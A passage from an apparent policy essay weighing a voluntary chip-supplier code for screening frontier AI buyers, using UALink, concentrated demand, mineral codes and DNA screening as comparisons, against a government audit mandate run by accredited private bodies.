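TSMC and the memory makers would be more useful for counting chips than for judging buyers. Suppose the memory makers ship enough memory for a million chips, but the designers' records account for only 900,000. An independent body that saw both sets of figures could ask where the other 100,000 went. Pooled records would expose laundered coltan in much the same way. Large data-centre operators are still the best point for safety checks, because they know who uses the chips and can cut those users off.

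### What happened when Nvidia's rivals wrote a standard without it

Nvidia's rivals have already tried to set a common standard, though for hardware rather than for screening buyers. AI data centres need fast links between their chips, and Nvidia has its own system, NVLink. In May 2024, AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Meta and Microsoft announced UALink, an open alternative whose first version was to connect up to 1,024 chips. Jackson (2024) explains in *Google, Microsoft, Meta and More to Develop Open Standard* that Nvidia had little to gain from joining, because it already dominated the market and wouldn't want to share its technology with its closest rivals.

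The UALink group grew quickly. According to the UALink Consortium, Amazon was on the board by the time the group became a formal consortium, and Alibaba, Apple and Synopsys joined it later. The consortium's review of 2025 reported more than 115 member companies.

However, membership didn't commit anyone to using the standard. Nvidia says Amazon is designing its Trainium4 AI chip to work with NVLink, Nvidia's link system. Amazon's chip unit will also be the first to work with Nvidia on a new type of custom memory. The chip designer MediaTek is also adopting NVLink for its custom AI chips, and Nvidia is investing $3.5 billion in the company (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek*).

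In December 2026 Marvell cancelled its native UALink switches, which would have connected the chips. It will instead run UALink over Ethernet, an older networking standard, and work on other Ethernet products (Shilov 2026, *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*).

UALink shows that chip companies that compete fiercely can write a detailed standard together. They even included a Chinese cloud firm, which would be very difficult under a code for screening buyers. But Nvidia, the largest supplier, stayed out and then won over a UALink board member with its own product. UALink also promised its members cheaper equipment and less dependence on Nvidia, whereas a safety code would mostly cost them sales. If members drift away from UALink even though it should make them money, they will probably abandon a safety code faster.

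The comparison isn't entirely fair, because UALink has to outperform a rival technology that keeps improving, while a buyer code could succeed by being adequate. Nvidia would also have no competing product to protect, and it might prefer a shared code if its own vetting keeps causing scandals.

### Few suppliers and few large buyers

The chip market looks more suitable for a joint code than most of the markets in the table. A handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, and demand is also concentrated. In 2026, a Marvell executive said that about four companies account for more than 75% of the market for data-centre infrastructure (张, *AI基础设施撞上“墙”*). An auditor could cover most of the world's AI computing power by visiting a few dozen operators, far fewer than the 200 or so smelters that have passed an audit for the original four metals.

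A refusal would also harm a buyer more than in the DNA market, where a laboratory can send the same order to another supplier the same day. A developer that moves away from Nvidia has to adapt its software and then wait for chips. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background paper for the OECD (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), reports that these markets have high barriers to entry and that demand often exceeds supply. Buyers therefore have a good reason to pass the audit, since switching may take months even if another supplier is willing to sell.

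But having few buyers also gives each buyer a lot of power. A supplier can refuse a start-up fairly easily, but not a company that buys a fifth of its output. Losing such a customer would cost the supplier more than three times the 6% that each supplier lost by refusing unsafe buyers in the original example. The largest buyers can also design their own chips if they are unhappy with a supplier. A voluntary code would therefore be weakest against the companies that train the most powerful models.

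### The case against a private code

There is no agreed definition of an AI developer that is safe enough to sell to. A vague standard would leave auditors to make political and scientific judgments in private, while a precise one might measure paperwork instead of safety. Mineral and diamond codes also had trouble with definitions, but tin smelters and rough diamonds were easier to identify.

Large companies could also use the code to keep out smaller ones. The fee would be a smaller obstacle than meeting the standard, which could cost far more. An operator at the 10-megawatt limit needs about 7,000 chips, and $1 million in fees would add about 0.35% to their price. If it takes ten people to run the tests and guard the models, that is 0.2% of the staff at a developer with 5,000 employees and 20% at one with 50. Suppliers that own stakes in some of their buyers would have a further reason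 to disadvantage the rest.

Jackson and Hogg call these cross-holdings a competition issue and warn that the risk of collusion may grow as parts of the industry mature. An independent body with outside experts on its board would help, and so would a lighter standard for developers whose models are well behind the frontier. However, a dishonest company could try to stay just below the threshold for the full standard.

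Governments are also setting more of the terms for chip sales, so suppliers may see no reason to add their own. A private code might put them at odds with officials. Republican attorneys general attacked insurers for joint climate commitments, and they could do the same to chip suppliers that refused a lawful American company over its safety policy. Such a refusal would be especially hard to defend if the government had already approved the sale.

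### A government rule with audits run by industry

A government could instead require large data centres and frontier developers to pass an audit before they buy chips, and have accredited private bodies do the audits. Suppliers wouldn't need a joint agreement to refuse a buyer, and a smaller rival couldn't win customers by selling to buyers that hadn't passed. If the law also covered operating a data centre, Google and Amazon would have to pass even when they used their own chips.

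The nuclear operators' institute worked roughly like this, because a federal regulator backed the industry's inspectors. Banks also run their own customer checks under laws with large fines. Schneier on Security's *It’s Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up* argues that chip companies have put profits ahead of compliance because the penalties are too small. It compares TD Bank's fine of almost $2 billion for weak money-laundering checks with a $95 million fine for export violations by Cadence, which sells chip-design software.

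Proposals differ in how much they would leave to industry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have governments or an international body require large cloud firms to verify their customers, record what AI projects those customers plan and check that the customers comply with safety rules. Regulators would inspect the firms' records directly. That is safer than relying on auditors who want repeat business, but it needs a regulator with enough technical staff. Accredited auditors could start sooner, but officials would need to repeat some of their audits and ban auditors who miss obvious problems.

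A mandate has its own weaknesses. It doesn't apply abroad unless other countries copy it or Washington makes it a condition of exporting chips. Many governments would resent that condition, and officials could use the audits to favour allies or extract unrelated concessions. A new administration can also drop the rule, as Trump's did with the 2024 framework for DNA screening.

A mandate looks considerably stronger than a private code because it deals with the small rival, the cloud firms and most of the legal risk. It does little about Huawei and won't make the standard less vague. It also needs political support that doesn't exist yet. The accord says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". But on the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that the government wouldn't support "guardrails" or other limits on AI, as Rugaber and colleagues report.

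Until that changes, suppliers and developers could test a standard voluntarily, starting with the audits due under the accord. DNA suppliers had screened orders for more than a decade before the US government made screening a condition of research funding, so officials could build on existing checks.
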